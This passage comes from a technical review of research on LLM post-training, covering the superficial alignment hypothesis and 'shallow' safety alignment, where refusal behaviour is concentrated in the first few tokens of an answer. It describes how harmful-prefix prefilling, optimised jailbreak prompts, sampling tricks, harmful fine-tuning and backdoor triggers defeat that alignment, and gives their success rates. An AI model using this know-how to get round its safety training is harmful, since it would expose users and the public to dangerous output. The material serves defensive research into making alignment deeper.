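No general method can compute task complexity. Finding a 4,358-bit program that scores 72.2% proves that the shortest program that scores as well is no longer than that, but a shorter one may exist. All the lengths in the paper are therefore upper bounds. The researchers tried to tighten them by combining training data with a few learned weights in one program, without success. They do not know whether this failed because the bounds are already close to the true values or because the method was poor.

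The training method can make a large difference. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) designed an adapter in which a few trained numbers control fixed random changes throughout the network. Training 13 such numbers, or 26 bytes, with reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's GSM8K score from 76% to 91%. Supervised training of 13 numbers raised it to only 83%. With 120 numbers, supervised training reached 84% and reinforcement learning reached 95%. Vergara-Browne's team trained its adapters with supervised methods, so reinforcement learning might well have produced shorter programs.

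The example is less dramatic than it looks. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already gone through post-training, and its developers may have included similar problems in its pretraining data. In the paper's second set of experiments, which used different settings, training 13 numbers raised the model's score from 88.2% to 91.8%, so part of the larger gain in the first set may reflect the test setup. On six maths tests, most of them harder, training 13 numbers raised the average from 40.3% to 50.1%, while training the whole model raised it to 55.2%.

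Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised training needs more capacity than reinforcement learning because the model has to learn every detail of the example answers, whether or not it affects the score. Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit of useful information per attempt. Their GSM8K runs used 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each and three passes, so the rewards carried at most 90,000 bits in total, or about 11 kilobytes.

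*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights can recover up to half of a performance gap. It too gives its results as upper bounds. Neither study counts the code that applies the change. Vergara-Browne's script for a LoRA adapter is 8,376 bits, about 40 times the size of the 13 numbers.

### Free software and free computing time

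The script lengths depend on the decision by Vergara-Browne and colleagues to write their programs in Python and not count libraries, the ready-made code that a script can call. In theory, the choice of machine changes every task complexity by no more than a fixed amount, but that amount could easily be larger than a whole program of 4,358 bits. They admit that someone could abuse the rule by hiding an entire solution in a library, and say that they did not do so. The libraries they used contain general tools for running and training models, so the rule probably does not distort the comparison between tasks. But it does mean that "a few hundred bytes" is accurate only to within an order of magnitude at best.

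The definition also ignores computing time, so a program counts as short if its code is short, even if it trains a model for weeks. This matters for reinforcement learning, where a program needs little more than the problems, a way of checking answers and a call to a library. Sun and colleagues' model, for example, could solve some programming puzzles only after training. If the puzzles and their tests compress well, the program that repeats this training is short, and the definition counts the new skill as superficial, although most people would call it learning.

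A short program, like a short training run, can teach a model new facts. Suppose developers teach a model the randomly assigned seven-digit telephone numbers of 10,000 people. Each number takes $\log_2 10^7 \approx 23.3$ bits, so the whole list takes about 233,000 bits, or 29 kilobytes. That is less than a fifth of the size of the 151-kilobyte program that Vergara-Browne and colleagues offer as an example of how little information adaptation requires.

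### What would refute the hypothesis

The definition does not set values for "relatively small" and "relatively high". Vergara-Browne and colleagues say they see no principled way to choose one pair, so they report the whole curve of lengths and scores. This is a reasonable way to present the data, but it means that no result would count against the hypothesis. If a task needs a long program, a supporter can lower the target score or call the program short.

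The word "many" makes the hypothesis even harder to refute, since a hundred difficult tasks would still leave many others. The measurements can't refute it either, because they are upper bounds. A short program is evidence for the hypothesis, but when a search finds only long ones, a better search might have found a shorter one, as is probably true for SmolLM3.

For some tasks, a critic can prove that no short program exists. There are fewer than $2^b$ programs shorter than $b$ bits, so most random lists of telephone numbers cannot have a program much shorter than the list. With enough random facts, the required length exceeds any fixed limit. Such tasks show the hypothesis cannot hold for every task, though hardly anyone claims it does. Nobody knows how to prove a similar minimum length for mathematics or programming.

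The other half of the definition, that the tasks are complex without the model, is also unmeasured. Measuring it would require estimating the length of the shortest program that solves school maths from scratch, which the researchers say is difficult. They suggest that the difference $C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ could one day help people judge whether releasing a model's weights makes a harmful task easier, but calculating it also requires an estimate of $C(T_\delta)$, the task's complexity without the model.

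School maths and translation are almost certainly complex tasks. IFEval may not be, because its scoring checks only rules such as "use only lowercase" or "do not use commas", not whether the answer makes sense. Even a model with random weights reached 26.6% after training. A hand-written script that recognises the common rules and prints suitable filler might score quite well without any language model. If so, the IFEval results do not support the hypothesis, because the task was already simple without pretraining.

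To test a version of the hypothesis that could fail, researchers would need to fix its terms before the experiment. They could choose a list of tasks, a score for each, the share of tasks that must succeed, a maximum program length, and a limit on the computing time for both finding and running the program. If most tasks failed, the result would refute that version but not a looser one. The tasks should be ones that developers had not used in post-training, and a model pretrained without any relevant text should fail them under the same limits.

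### A measure of teaching

Donoway and colleagues propose a measure that is meant to separate elicitation from teaching. It uses the same kind of compression. Before each training example, the current model encodes the correct answer, at a cost that depends on how much the answer surprises it, and then trains on that example. The sum of these costs is the length of the whole training set as seen by a model that learns along the way. From this sum they subtract what the same number of new answers would cost after training:

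$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - n \, L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

EDL stands for excess description length. The loss $\ell$ measures how poorly the model predicted answer $y_i$ to question $x_i$ before it trained on that example, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the final model's average loss on new questions. The difference is the information that the model took from the training data and can use on new questions.

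Suppose there are 1,000 examples, and encoding an answer takes 12 bits at the start and 2 bits at the end. If the number of bits drops to 2 after ten examples, the excess is only 100 bits, which suggests that the model mostly needed to be shown what to do. If it falls steadily over all 1,000 examples, the excess is about 5,000 bits, and teaching is a more plausible explanation. The final performance is the same in both cases.

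*Bits That Count* (ICML 2026) applied this measure to tasks that included arithmetic, science questions and following instructions. It found that elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, and that a single example was sometimes enough. In controlled experiments, the pattern depended on whether the model had relevant prior knowledge. The task-complexity experiments lack this kind of control. If ordinary post-training showed the pattern of teaching on many important tasks, that would be evidence against the superficial alignment hypothesis.

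The measure has limits too. It depends on the training method, so an inefficient method could make elicitation look like teaching. Donoway and colleagues also note that learning the answer format can cause an early drop in code length unrelated to gaining an ability. Because the measure counts only what helps with new questions, it is close to zero for random answers. A model that memorised 10,000 telephone numbers would have learned 29 kilobytes of new facts, but its excess description length would be almost zero because none of those numbers helps to predict another person's.

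## Safety training and the first few tokens of an answer

Chen and colleagues got base models to refuse bluntly worded harmful requests by changing only the output layer, so refusing seems to require little change to the network. Qi and colleagues argued in June 2024 that safety training acts mainly on the opening of an answer. They compared two open base models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B, with their aligned versions.

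### The definition and the test requests

"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" distinguishes shallow safety alignment, which mainly affects a model's "very first few output tokens", from deep safety alignment, which lets a model return to a refusal even after it has started a harmful answer.

The definition doesn't say how many tokens count as few. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer a formal version with two positions in the answer, $t_1 \leq t_2$. Alignment is shallow if

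$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{data}} \,\|\, P_{\text{aligned}}) < \varepsilon_1 \ \text{ for } t < t_1, \qquad \|P_{\text{aligned}} - P_{\text{base}}\| < \varepsilon_2 \ \text{ for } t > t_2.$$

Each distribution is over the next token, given the request and the first $t$ tokens of the answer. $P_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of responses in the safety training data. Before $t_1$, the aligned model closely matches that data, and after $t_2$ it is almost the same as the base model. This definition is more exact, but it sets no limit on $t_2$. In an answer of 300 tokens, $t_2 = 5$ and $t_2 = 250$ would both satisfy it, although only the first is shallow in the ordinary sense.

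The test requests come from HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5, and only answers with a 5 counted towards the harmfulness rate. An answer that scored 4 therefore counted as safe, even if it gave a malicious user some help.

The aligned models' refusals usually opened with the same few words. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and the aligned Gemma began with "I am unable" in 96.7%. In *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on 50 requests from AdvBench. Every refusal began with "I", and 96% began with "I cannot fulfill". These openings are only a few tokens long, while one refusal that Qi and colleagues quote runs to 325 tokens.

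### A base model that begins with a refusal

To find out how much the opening matters, the researchers started the model's answer with the first words of a refusal and let the model continue. This table shows the harmfulness rates for three of the five prefixes they tried.

| Model | No prefix | "I apologize" | "I am unable" | "I apologize, but I cannot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base | 68.6% | 14.4% | 8.1% | 2.1% |
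| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-7B, base | 85.4% | 14.1% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Gemma-7B, aligned | 2.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With the longest of these prefixes, the two base models gave harmful answers to about seven and three of the 330 requests, respectively. With that prefix, Gemma's base model was slightly safer than its aligned version without one. Qi and colleagues explain that text that begins with a refusal does not usually go on to do what was asked, and that a model should already have learned this pattern in pretraining. Safety training could therefore take a shortcut by making the first few words of a refusal very likely and leaving the rest to the base model.

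This fits the superficial alignment hypothesis well, at least for refusals. Lin and colleagues had also used a prompt to make base models refuse harmful requests. But Llama-2, like the base models in their experiments, may have learned some of this from chatbot answers in its pretraining text.

The experiment shows that a base model can easily continue a refusal, but it does not test whether the model can tell when to refuse. The researchers made that choice for it by supplying the prefix. A base model that starts every answer with "I apologize, but I cannot" would presumably also refuse a request for a cake recipe. A large part of what safety training has to achieve is getting the model to recognise which requests are harmful before it writes its first word.

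The table also gives some evidence against the strictest reading of the claim. When the answer was made to start with "I apologize", the base Llama-2 still gave a harmful answer 14.4% of the time, while the chat version never did. Both had the same opening, so the difference must come from later tokens, though these could be the very next ones, since the longer prefix removed most of the gap. "I apologize" can still lead to "for the delay" or to a warning followed by the harmful content.

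Gu and colleagues used the uniform openings as a defence. Their method draws the first token of every answer from those that usually begin the aligned model's refusals, then lets the model continue normally. They report much less harmful output from aligned models under attack, with little loss of usefulness. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the forced token would almost always be "I", which can begin either a helpful answer or a refusal. If the method works as reported, the aligned model must still be using the request after the first token to decide whether to help or refuse.

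### Divergence along a harmful answer

The prefix experiment shows that a shortcut exists, but not that safety training uses it. To test this, Qi and colleagues needed text that continues past the point where an aligned model would normally refuse. They had a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo without its safety training write a harmful answer to each of the 330 requests. The base and aligned models then read the same request $x$ and the same harmful answer $y$. At each position $k$, the researchers computed

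$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(P_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\|\, P_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\right),$$

where $y_{<k}$ is the part of the answer before position $k$. At the first position, the models have seen only the request, so the divergence reflects how differently they would begin. At the fiftieth, they have also seen 49 tokens of a harmful answer. A high divergence there could mean that the aligned model is trying to stop, while a low one means that it would continue much as the base model would.

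For both Llama and Gemma, the KL divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than later. The researchers conclude that most of the divergence produced by safety alignment is in the opening tokens, and that current models probably do use the shortcut.

The word "budget" is misleading if it refers to the whole answer. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports a divergence of about 1.8 at early positions and 0.5 at late ones for Llama 3.1 8B, also on HEx-PHI requests. If the first five tokens had a divergence of 1.8 each and the next 95 had 0.5 each, the opening would add up to 9 and the rest to 47.5. The opening would then account for only 16% of the total, even though its divergence per token is higher.

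A difference of 0.5 is not negligible either. If the aligned model gives two tokens 90% and 10% and the base model gives them 40% and 60%, the divergence is about 0.55. An average of 0.5 could come either from many small differences in style or from a few positions where the models strongly disagree. Only the second would suggest that the aligned model sometimes leans toward turning back.

The models' behaviour supports the claim more directly than the averages do. Safety fails far more often when an answer does not begin as a refusal. Qi and colleagues found this in the models they tested, and Bach and colleagues found it in newer ones, including Qwen3-8B. In another experiment, Qi and colleagues found that a few steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples change the model's distribution most at the opening tokens.

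### When only the first token changes

Qi and colleagues use an extreme case to explain how a model can pass a safety test while most of its harmful behaviour remains. Let $h$ be a harmful answer to the request $x$, with first token $h_1$ and remaining tokens $h_{>1}$. The probability of the whole answer is

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1).$$

Suppose training reduces the probability of the first token to 0 and leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at 1. The product is 0, so the model never writes this answer when it starts from the beginning. But if the first token is already there, the model still writes the rest with certainty.

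If safety training lowers the probability of a harmful answer's first token from 80% to 0.1%, the whole answer becomes 800 times less likely, even if every later token remains as likely as before, given the text that precedes it.

Suppose the base model begins with $h_1$ 80% of the time and with a refusal 20% of the time, while the aligned model always begins with the refusal. The KL divergence between them is then $\ln(1/0.2) \approx 1.61$ at the first position and zero at every later position of the harmful answer, so the plot would have a single spike at the start.

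An ordinary safety test would not detect this, because the model writes its own answers from the first token, and those answers never reach the part of its behavior that training left unchanged. A model can therefore have a harmfulness rate of 0% whether its alignment is shallow or deep. Deep alignment also requires that the probability of a harmful continuation, $P(h_{>k} \mid x, h_{\leq k})$, stays low for any number $k$ of harmful tokens already written.

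The case is simpler than real training because setting the probability of $h_1$ to zero rules out only the harmful answers that begin with that token. Real training has to make every harmful opening unlikely, and there are many. Giving nearly all the probability to a few stock refusals makes them all unlikely at once, which is consistent with the uniform openings of Llama and Gemma.

The example proves that a model can look safe even if its safety alignment is shallow, but not that real models are this shallow. Llama 3.1's late divergence is about 0.5, well above the example's zero.

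### How much of the fall is general

The difference between an aligned model's predictions and its base model's shrinks over the course of a harmful answer. This does not by itself show that safety training is shallow, because Lin and colleagues found a similar decline on mostly ordinary requests, a similarity that Qi and colleagues acknowledge. Part of the decline may have nothing to do with safety, since any two models tend to agree more on later tokens, which are easier to predict.

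Lyu and colleagues measured this predictability in base models. They used 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful response, and recorded the probability that the base model assigned to each actual next token. In both Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, this probability rose sharply after the first few positions and stayed much higher, for refusals and harmful responses alike. No aligned model was involved, so safety training cannot have caused the rise.

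The base model also adapts to the style of the answer. GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful answers in the KL measurement, and after a few tokens of a chatbot's answer, a base model can predict the style of the rest fairly well. The aligned model can do so from the start. The base model's adaptation would therefore reduce the divergence even if the answers were harmless.

Qi and colleagues found another sign of a general effect when they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on two harmless tasks, summarising conversations and writing database queries. The gradient, which measures how strongly each token pushes the model's weights to change, was much larger for the first few tokens than for later ones, as in harmful fine-tuning. Their explanation is that the chat model had become very confident in openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the new examples went straight to the answer. Different kinds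 of training conflict most at the opening, whether or not they concern safety.

But predictable text cannot explain away the low divergence late in a harmful answer. A model with deep safety alignment should want to stop there, however easy the next harmful word is to predict. Suppose the base model gives only 0.1% to a token that would begin a refusal, and the aligned model gives it 90%. Treating all other tokens as one, the divergence at this position is

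$$0.9 \ln \frac{0.9}{0.001} + 0.1 \ln \frac{0.1}{0.999} \approx 6.12 - 0.23 = 5.89.$$

The base model's certainty makes the divergence larger in this case. Lyu and colleagues also point out that their measured probabilities were around 0.5, well below the near-certainty their theory assumes, which left plenty of room for the models to differ. When Qi and colleagues trained a model to return to a refusal partway through harmful answers, the divergence late in the answer rose much higher.

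The measurement is therefore good evidence that the aligned models mostly continue a harmful answer once it is under way. It is weaker evidence about how the effect of safety training is distributed across token positions, because some of the fall from early to late positions would probably occur after any kind of chat training.

### A comparison that would isolate safety

Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat differ in everything that Meta trained the chat version to do, including how to greet a user and lay out a list. A large divergence between them at the first token therefore reflects these differences as well as refusal training.

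One remedy is to measure the same pair of models on harmless requests too, using answers of similar length and style from the same writer. The difference between the two curves would then be a rough estimate of the part due to safety. In this invented example, the harmful curve is the same in both cases, but the conclusions are opposite:

| | Early divergence | Late divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 2.0 | 0.5 |
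| Case A: harmless answers | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Case A: difference | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Case B: harmless answers | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Case B: difference | 0.1 | 0.1 |

In case A, the extra divergence on harmful answers almost disappears after the first few tokens, as expected if safety alignment is shallow. In case B, the extra divergence stays the same throughout the answer, so none of the fall in total divergence is specific to harmful answers. Subtraction gives only an approximate value for the extra divergence, because the divergences from two kinds of training do not simply add up.

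Bach and colleagues made a similar comparison using a different measure. At each position, they counted "base-favored tokens", which are tokens that the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. They took harmful requests from HEx-PHI and harmless ones from Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions.

| | First three positions | From the sixteenth position on |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 45 | 35 |
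| Harmless | 30 | 25 |
| Difference | 15 | 10 |

The count fell by 22% on harmful requests and by 17% on harmless ones. Bach and colleagues take the decline as confirmation of shallow alignment, but the similar decline on harmless requests suggests that much of it isn't specific to harmful content. The difference between the two counts shrank by a third. If that difference measures the effect of safety training, two thirds of the effect was still present well after the opening of the answer.

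These counts are not conclusive, though. They don't measure how large each difference in probability is, and the most frequent base-favored tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words, which may have little to do with safety. Only the harmful contexts included text meant to get past a refusal. The paper also compares the base model of Llama 3.1 with an instruction-tuned model from Llama 3, so part of the difference may come from the change in Llama version.

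*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) studies the effect of token position in another way, by comparing a model's next-token distributions with and without extra context in the prompt for handling harmful requests. The weights are identical in both cases, so chat training cannot cause the difference. The comparison uses 500 of the model's own completions of harmful prompts.

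The analysis then splits the average divergence for each kind of token into a baseline and a remainder. The baseline is the average divergence at the positions where that token appears. If a token appears at two positions with averages of 1.0 and 0.4, its baseline is 0.7. If its own average is 0.9, the remaining 0.2 is specific to the token. This prevents a token from looking important only because it tends to come first. But the baseline comes from harmful prompts alone, so it can't separate a general decline in divergence from one that is specific to safety.

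The most convincing test would give two copies of the same base model identical post-training, except that only one would be trained on refusals and other safety data. Researchers would measure how much the two models diverge on harmful answers and on matched harmless ones. The divergence on harmful answers would show where in an answer safety training acts, and the divergence on harmless ones would show how much it also changes answers to ordinary requests. Outsiders cannot run this test on Llama 2 because Meta has not published the data it used to align the model, but they could try it with a fully documented model such as Olmo 3.

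### Measurements on newer models

Qi and colleagues chose Llama 2 (2023) and Gemma-7B (2024) because they considered the models' safety training closest to that of leading commercial models at the time. Developers have since changed both stages of training, and many newer models reason at length before they answer. In these models, the first few tokens of the output may be part of the reasoning, and a refusal may come hundreds of tokens later.

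None of the later studies repeats the original measurement by comparing a pretrained base model from 2025 or 2026 with its ordinary aligned version on a fixed set of harmful answers. Bach and colleagues' figures of 1.8 and 0.5 come closest, but they are for Llama 3.1, a model from 2024. Bach and colleagues also seem to have measured the divergence while the model generated text, instead of using the same harmful answers for every model.

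*A2D* (2025) adapted the measurement to diffusion language models, which can fill in the tokens of an answer in any order. It found that the divergence between aligned and unaligned models also fell as decoding went on, and concluded that alignment in diffusion models is shallow too. Since an early decoding step in these models need not produce an early word, the result suggests that the amount of text already fixed matters, and not just a token's place in the answer. Shallow safety training would produce this pattern, but a general effect of context would look the same.

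For reasoning models, *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) compared a model before and after its own method of safety training, on both a safety dataset and a general one. The divergence stayed high throughout the answers on the safety data and very low on the general data. The original study lacked this kind of paired comparison, which shows that the divergence does not have to fall at later tokens. However, the method was designed to change the model's reasoning about safety, so the result provides little evidence about how deep ordinary safety training goes in reasoning models.

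The most recent study, *SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The researchers told each model to assess the user's intent, write down a decision to comply or refuse, and only then reply. They then used reinforcement learning to improve the decisions. The paper reports that this training changed the next-token distributions most around the decision, not at the first few tokens, and that the change gradually vanished at later tokens.

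This finding is hard to interpret because all the models read the same reply, which the original chat model had written without the new instructions. That reply therefore contained no assessment or decision. The researchers took the position of the decision from other answers, which the models had written themselves. The peak shows that training had its largest effect some way into the reply, but not that the models were making a decision at that point.

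Ma and colleagues also ran a new form of the refusal-prefix experiment. On 104 harmful requests, they replaced each model's written decision with "refuse" and let it write the reply. Both models then gave a safe reply every time, even without the reinforcement learning. When they inserted the opposite decision, the versions without the reinforcement learning became much less safe, while the trained versions remained far safer. An early commitment still has a strong effect in a model from 2025, but this training also changed how the models wrote the reply that followed.

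Their starting models had already been through post-training, including training to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Unlike the experiment with the base versions of Llama-2 and Gemma, the perfect score therefore cannot show that pretraining alone is enough for a model to continue a refusal.

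## Why safety training stops early, and training that goes deeper

Qi and colleagues attribute shallow safety alignment to gaps in the training data and to how reinforcement learning samples answers. Later papers look for the cause in the gradients. The remedy depends on the cause, because missing examples are easy to add, while a gradient that is too weak at late positions in an answer would be harder to fix.

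### Missing examples and missing penalties

In supervised training, the model imitates human experts, who write refusals that begin immediately. Nobody would naturally write half a page of harmful instructions and then an apology, so the data contains no examples of stopping partway through a harmful answer.

Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers, so it can fill this gap only if some of those answers begin with harmful content. A model that has learned to refuse at once almost never writes such an opening. If it does so 0.1% of the time, only about ten of 10,000 sampled answers to harmful requests will contain one, which gives training few chances to penalise what follows.

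This explanation fits RLHF better than DPO. In DPO, the rejected response can be a complete harmful answer, so training can lower the probability of its later tokens too.

The KL penalty in RLHF may also favour a change at the opening. Qi and colleagues write of a KL "budget" that alignment spends mostly on the first few tokens, though they do not list the penalty as a cause. The argument goes as follows. For whole answers, the divergence of the trained model $P$ from the starting model $Q$ is a sum over positions, averaged over answers that $P$ writes:

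$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim P}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(P(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, Q(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\right)\right]$$

The smallest change that makes a model always refuse, measured by KL divergence from the starting model, is to drop all other answers and keep the original refusals in the same proportions. If the starting model refuses with probability $p$, this divergence is $\ln(1/p)$, or 1.61 for $p = 20\%$ and 4.61 for $p = 1\%$. When the first token determines whether the answer is a refusal, all of the divergence occurs at that token. Also changing the wording of refusals would increase the divergence.

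The penalty still allows deeper changes. It applies only to text that the trained model writes, so if the model never starts a harmful answer, changing how it would continue one affects neither the penalty nor the reward.

### A theorem about confident predictions

Lyu and colleagues start from the tendency of language models to continue a text in the way it began, which they call autoregressive consistency. After "I cannot fulfill your request", a base model can already predict much of the rest of the refusal, so it learns little from the later tokens.

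Their theorem assumes an extreme version of this. For every response in the safety data, whether a refusal or a harmful answer, and for every $\varepsilon > 0$, there must be a position $t_c$ after which the base model gives each actual next token a probability above $1 - \varepsilon$.

Such confident predictions are hard to change, because a small change in a token's score then barely affects its probability. If two tokens have equal scores, each has a probability of 50%, and raising one score by 1 moves its token to 73%. If one token leads by 7, it has 99.9%, and lowering its score by 1 still leaves it above 99.7%. Lyu and colleagues show that beyond $t_c$, the gradient of the next-token probabilities with respect to the weights $\theta$ satisfies

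$$\left\| \nabla_\theta P(\cdot \mid x, y_{\leq t}) \right\| < C\sqrt{2\varepsilon},$$

where $C$ limits how strongly the weights can affect the scores. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the limit is $0.14\,C$, and for $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ it is $0.014\,C$. Late refusal tokens therefore contribute little to training, and the model's late predictions in harmful answers resist change.

The theorem extends this from one training step to $K$ steps of supervised training or DPO. If no gradient is larger than $G$ and the step size $\eta$ satisfies

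$$\eta \leq \frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon + \varepsilon_2} - \sqrt{\varepsilon}}{\alpha K G},$$

the next-token distributions beyond $t_c$ end up no further than $\varepsilon_2$ from the base model's. The constant $\alpha$ depends on $C$ and on a similar limit for second derivatives.

Base models are far less confident than the theorem requires. Lyu and colleagues reply that the average confidence they measured at late positions, around 0.5, is already high for open-ended text, where many continuations are acceptable. They claim only that the data support a softer version of the assumption. But with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the limit becomes $C$, which is larger than this gradient can ever be, so the theorem doesn't constrain the gradient at all.

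Gradients are plausibly weaker at late positions, but a rough calculation suggests that this effect alone is too small to explain why the model's predictions there would change so little. In supervised training, the push on the correct token's score is one minus its probability. This push is 0.99 for an opening token that the base model gives a probability of 1%, and it averages 0.5 for late tokens with an average probability of 0.5. The late push is about half as strong per token, but a long refusal has hundreds of late tokens.

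The condition on the step size is another limitation. Because no gradient exceeds $G$, the weights can move at most $K\eta G$ in total, and the theorem requires this distance to be small. Late predictions then change little, but the theorem does not prove that such a short distance is enough to make the model refuse. Lyu and colleagues assume that training succeeds at the opening. The theorem also does not cover reinforcement learning.

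### Two other accounts of the gradient

Bach and colleagues argue that later positions in an answer receive weaker gradients regardless of the training data, which would leave safety training incomplete there. They say that early tokens have shorter chains of dependency and influence every prediction that follows, while a late token mainly affects its own prediction. However, a language model uses the same weights and the same number of layers at every position, so it has no separate set of late weights that could remain undertrained.

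Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, start from the probability $S$ that a model's answer is acceptable. If training slightly changes the next-token probabilities, $S$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta S \approx \mathbb{E}_x \sum_{l} \sum_{y_{<l}} P(y_{<l} \mid x) \sum_i q(i)\, \Delta P(i \mid x, y_{<l}),$$

where $q(i)$ is the chance that the answer ends up acceptable if token $i$ comes next. The factor $P(y_{<l} \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes the preceding text in the first place. Suppose it writes a certain harmful opening 0.1% of the time. Raising its chance of turning back after that opening from zero to 90% then improves $S$ by only 0.09 percentage points.

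Huang and colleagues connect the formula to shallow alignment by noting that shorter prefixes are usually more probable than longer ones. This is true of individual prefixes, but the probabilities of all possible prefixes at any one position add up to one, so position 50 as a whole has the same weight as position 1. The formula mainly restates Qi and colleagues' point about reinforcement learning, that text the model rarely writes has little influence on the model's score.

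Another factor in their analysis explains the early concentration better. They show that the effect of changing the token scores is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of an acceptable answer given the text so far. Before the first token, $p$ might be 0.5 and the factor 0.25. After "I cannot", $p$ might be 0.99 and the factor about 0.01. Once the outcome is nearly settled, changing later tokens can hardly improve the score. This reasoning applies best to reinforcement learning, which optimizes such a score directly. Supervised training teaches the model to imitate every token of its examples, including those after the outcome is settled.

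### Training on recovery examples

Qi and colleagues tested whether they could deepen the alignment of Llama-2-7B-Chat by adding the missing examples. They collected 256 triples, each with a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. The original chat model wrote the refusals, and a copy without its safety training wrote the harmful answers. In a recovery example, the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer come first and the refusal follows abruptly, sometimes in the middle of a sentence. The model trains to minimise

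$$\alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,h,r),\,k}\left[-\log P_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\leq k})\right] + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}_{(x',y')}\left[-\log P_\theta(y' \mid x')\right].$$

In half the cases $k$ is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal, and in the rest it is a random number from 1 to 100. Only the refusal counts toward the loss, so the model does not learn to write the harmful opening. The second term uses harmless Alpaca instructions with the chat model's own answers, to keep its ordinary behaviour unchanged, and $\alpha$ is 0.2.

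They then measured how often the model failed under three kinds of attack:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful opening, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Harmful opening, 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Harmful opening, 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Harmful opening, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised prompts, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised prompts, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
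| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

In the sampling test, the researchers drew about 50 answers to each request and counted the most harmful one, so 11.3% is the share of requests on which at least one attempt succeeded. The model also diverged more from the base model late in harmful answers. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test with ordinary instructions, fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

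The experiment helps decide between the explanations. After about 160 training updates, the model usually refused even when its response already contained 40 tokens of a harmful answer. Late positions are therefore not inherently hard to train, although Bach and colleagues' account would suggest they are. Lyu and colleagues' theorem is compatible with the result, because a refusal is a very unlikely continuation of a harmful opening and so produces a large gradient. But the simplest explanation is the missing examples.

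Optimised prompts still succeeded on almost a fifth of the requests. Further training could also easily corrupt the model. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, it gave harmful answers 55.2% of the time, compared with 88.9% for the original chat model. When the harmful examples contained a hidden trigger, these rates were 80.0% and 90.9% on prompts that included the trigger. The recovery training helped more against accidental damage. Fine-tuning on a harmless summarisation dataset raised the original model's harmfulness rate to 23.4%, but the deeper model's to only 2.1%.

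Qi and colleagues lacked Meta's alignment data, so they could only add recovery examples to a finished chat model. They think it would be better to include such examples in the alignment training itself.

### Harmful text that appears later

Lyu and colleagues repeated the recovery training on the same chat model with the same safety data, and added a test in which harmful text appears partway through a refusal. They compared three versions of the model. The first was trained on ordinary refusals, and the second on refusals that follow a harmful opening of 50 tokens. For the third, they inserted harmful text at 32 random points in a refusal and trained the model to recover from the point where it was most likely to continue the harmful text. Each range in this table covers harmful texts of 25 to 100 tokens.

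| Safety training | Failures, harmful opening | Failures, harmful text inside a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3–84.3% | 76.6–85.8% |
| Recovery after an opening | 3.8–20.9% | 18.4–34.3% |
| Recovery from the worst point | 6.5–21.2% | 2.7–5.9% |

In Qi and colleagues' comparison, the model remained highly vulnerable after more safety training with ordinary refusals, so the recovery examples must have made the difference.

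The same table also shows that the benefit depends closely on the training examples. The version trained to recover after 50 tokens failed 3.8% of the time after a 25-token opening and 20.9% of the time after a 100-token opening. It did even worse when the harmful text came later in the answer. Training on a mixture of lengths, as Qi and colleagues did, might have worked better.

Lyu and colleagues conclude that extending safety training deeper into an answer is not enough, because a short harmful passage can make a model stop refusing even after it has written a long refusal. They propose training models to recover from harmful text anywhere in an answer. Their third version recovered much more reliably, and its failure rate on optimised prompts was 2.5%, compared with 34.5% for the original chat model.

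### Protecting the first five tokens

Qi and colleagues' other intervention leaves the alignment shallow and tries to preserve it. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, its harmfulness rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after only six updates. Since such training changes the opening tokens most, they penalised changes there. Their objective is

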